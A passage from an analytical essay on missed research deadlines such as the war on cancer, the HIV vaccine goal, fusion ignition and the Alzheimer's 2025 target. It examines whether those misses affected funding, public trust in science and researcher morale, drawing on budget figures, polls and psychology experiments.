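| Conquer cancer | 1976 | Missed | $762 million (1976) | $1 billion (1980), about 9% less after inflation |
| Understand speech | 1976 | Met | $3 million a year | No large program until the 1980s |
| HIV vaccine | 2007 | Missed | $660 million (2007) | $630 million (2010) |
| Fusion ignition | 2012 | Missed | A little under $500 million (2012) | A little over $500 million (2014) |
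| Prevent and treat Alzheimer's | 2025 | Missed | $3.8 billion (2025) | $3.9 billion (2026) |

The ignition figures cover the Energy Department's whole program for this kind of fusion, not just the work on ignition, and the department changed how it charged overhead costs during those years. The figures therefore show that the program survived, but not how much the laboratory could spend on reaching ignition.

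None of the four fields that missed a date had a large funding cut in the next few years, and the only program to lose its funding was the one that succeeded. This counts against the idea that funders always punish missed deadlines, though it does not show that missing one is harmless.

Four misses is a very small sample. If missing a deadline led to a large cut 30% of the time, there would still be about a 24% chance of seeing no large cuts after four misses (0.7^4 ≈ 0.24). If it led to one 50% of the time, that chance would be about 6%.

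That calculation also treats the four as a random sample, which they are not. People remember big national programs and keep good records of them. A small charity that promises a cure, misses the date and loses its donors may close without anyone writing its history. Congress would also find it hard to abandon research on cancer, HIV and Alzheimer's, whatever scientists had promised, because these diseases kill so many people.

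Sponsors tend to announce deadlines when public interest in a problem is unusually high and budgets are about to rise. Interest would probably fade in later years even without a deadline. A slowdown in funding after the deadline may therefore look like a punishment for missing it when funding is only returning to its normal pace.

A better study would list promises on the day they were announced, before anyone knew how they would turn out. Researchers could then match each field with a similar one that had no deadline, such as Alzheimer's with Parkinson's disease, and compare how their budgets changed after the deadline. They would need dozens of pairs, and would still have to explain why only one field in each pair got a deadline.

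### What the public makes of failed predictions

Opinion polls show little sign that missed research deadlines have damaged trust in science as a whole. The General Social Survey has measured Americans' confidence in the people running the scientific community since the early 1970s. The share expressing "a great deal" of confidence fluctuated around 40% during the 1970s, with no lasting fall after 1976.

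A national survey question about scientists in general is a crude test, because respondents may be thinking of physicists or the space program, and a drop in confidence among cancer patients would hardly affect the average. Larger changes have had other causes. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell from 87% in April 2020 to 73% in October 2023, a period dominated by arguments over the COVID-19 pandemic.

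Experiments can isolate the effect of being wrong, though they involve much smaller stakes. Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues (2007) had people judge two witnesses in a mock trial, one who was confident about everything and one who admitted to being unsure about a detail. At first people found the confident witness more believable. When both turned out to be wrong about that detail, they put more trust in the one who had expressed doubt. If people judge scientists in the same way, a sponsor who gives a firm date gains credibility at first but loses more of it after a miss than one who gives the odds of meeting it.

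Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) tested how the frequency of false alarms affects whether people follow advice. Participants played the manager of a road crew and decided each night whether to pay for salt, based on a forecast of freezing temperatures. More false alarms made people only somewhat less willing to follow advice to salt the roads. Telling people the probability of freezing helped them more than reducing the number of false alarms.

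How scientists respond to a failure also seems to matter. Charles Ebersole, Jordan Axt and Brian Nosek (2016) asked 4,786 American adults to rate imaginary scientists whose findings other researchers had failed to reproduce. People thought better of scientists who accepted that they might have been wrong or investigated the problem than of those who dismissed the new results. By that standard, HHS was wise to say openly that it had not met the 2025 goal.

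Sponsors may worry that they would lose support by admitting doubt at the start. In five experiments with a total of 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) showed some readers a statistic with a range around it and others only the single number. The range slightly reduced trust in the number and had little effect on trust in its source. But the experiments used facts such as unemployment figures, and a donor deciding whether to pay for a cure may be less tolerant of uncertainty.

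None of these experiments tested a public research deadline. People in a laboratory learn within minutes that a prediction failed, while someone who heard Clinton's 1997 deadline had ten years to forget it. To measure the effect directly, pollsters would have to ask the same people about a promise when they first hear it and again after the date passes, and include a group who never heard it. Families affected by the disease should be a separate group, since they have the most reason to remember. No published study of this kind appears to exist for any of the deadlines in the table, so claims that missed dates have reduced public trust in science rest mostly on anecdotes.

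### How researchers react

Researchers usually know that a date is unrealistic long before the public does, so any damage to their trust may come well before the deadline. The cancer center directors rebelled against the 2015 goal ten years before it was due, and the leaders of OpenAI's superalignment team left three years before their deadline.

In 2014, by contrast, Klunk and his fellow Alzheimer's researchers used the 2025 date to argue for a larger program rather than attacking the date. Shortly after the deadline, one group outside government told GAO in an interview that the field was close to major discoveries, partly because of the national project.

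Money may explain much of the difference. The cancer directors and OpenAI's team were both short of resources, while funding for Alzheimer's researchers rose almost ninefold. An unrealistic date may be much easier to tolerate when the sponsor provides the resources promised with it.

Scientists who depend on grants have good reason not to embarrass the people who award them, so their public statements are weak evidence of what they privately believe. An anonymous yearly survey would be more useful. If a sponsor asked its researchers how likely they were to meet the deadline and whether they still trusted its leaders, it could see whether trust fell when the schedule slipped or when the money failed to arrive.
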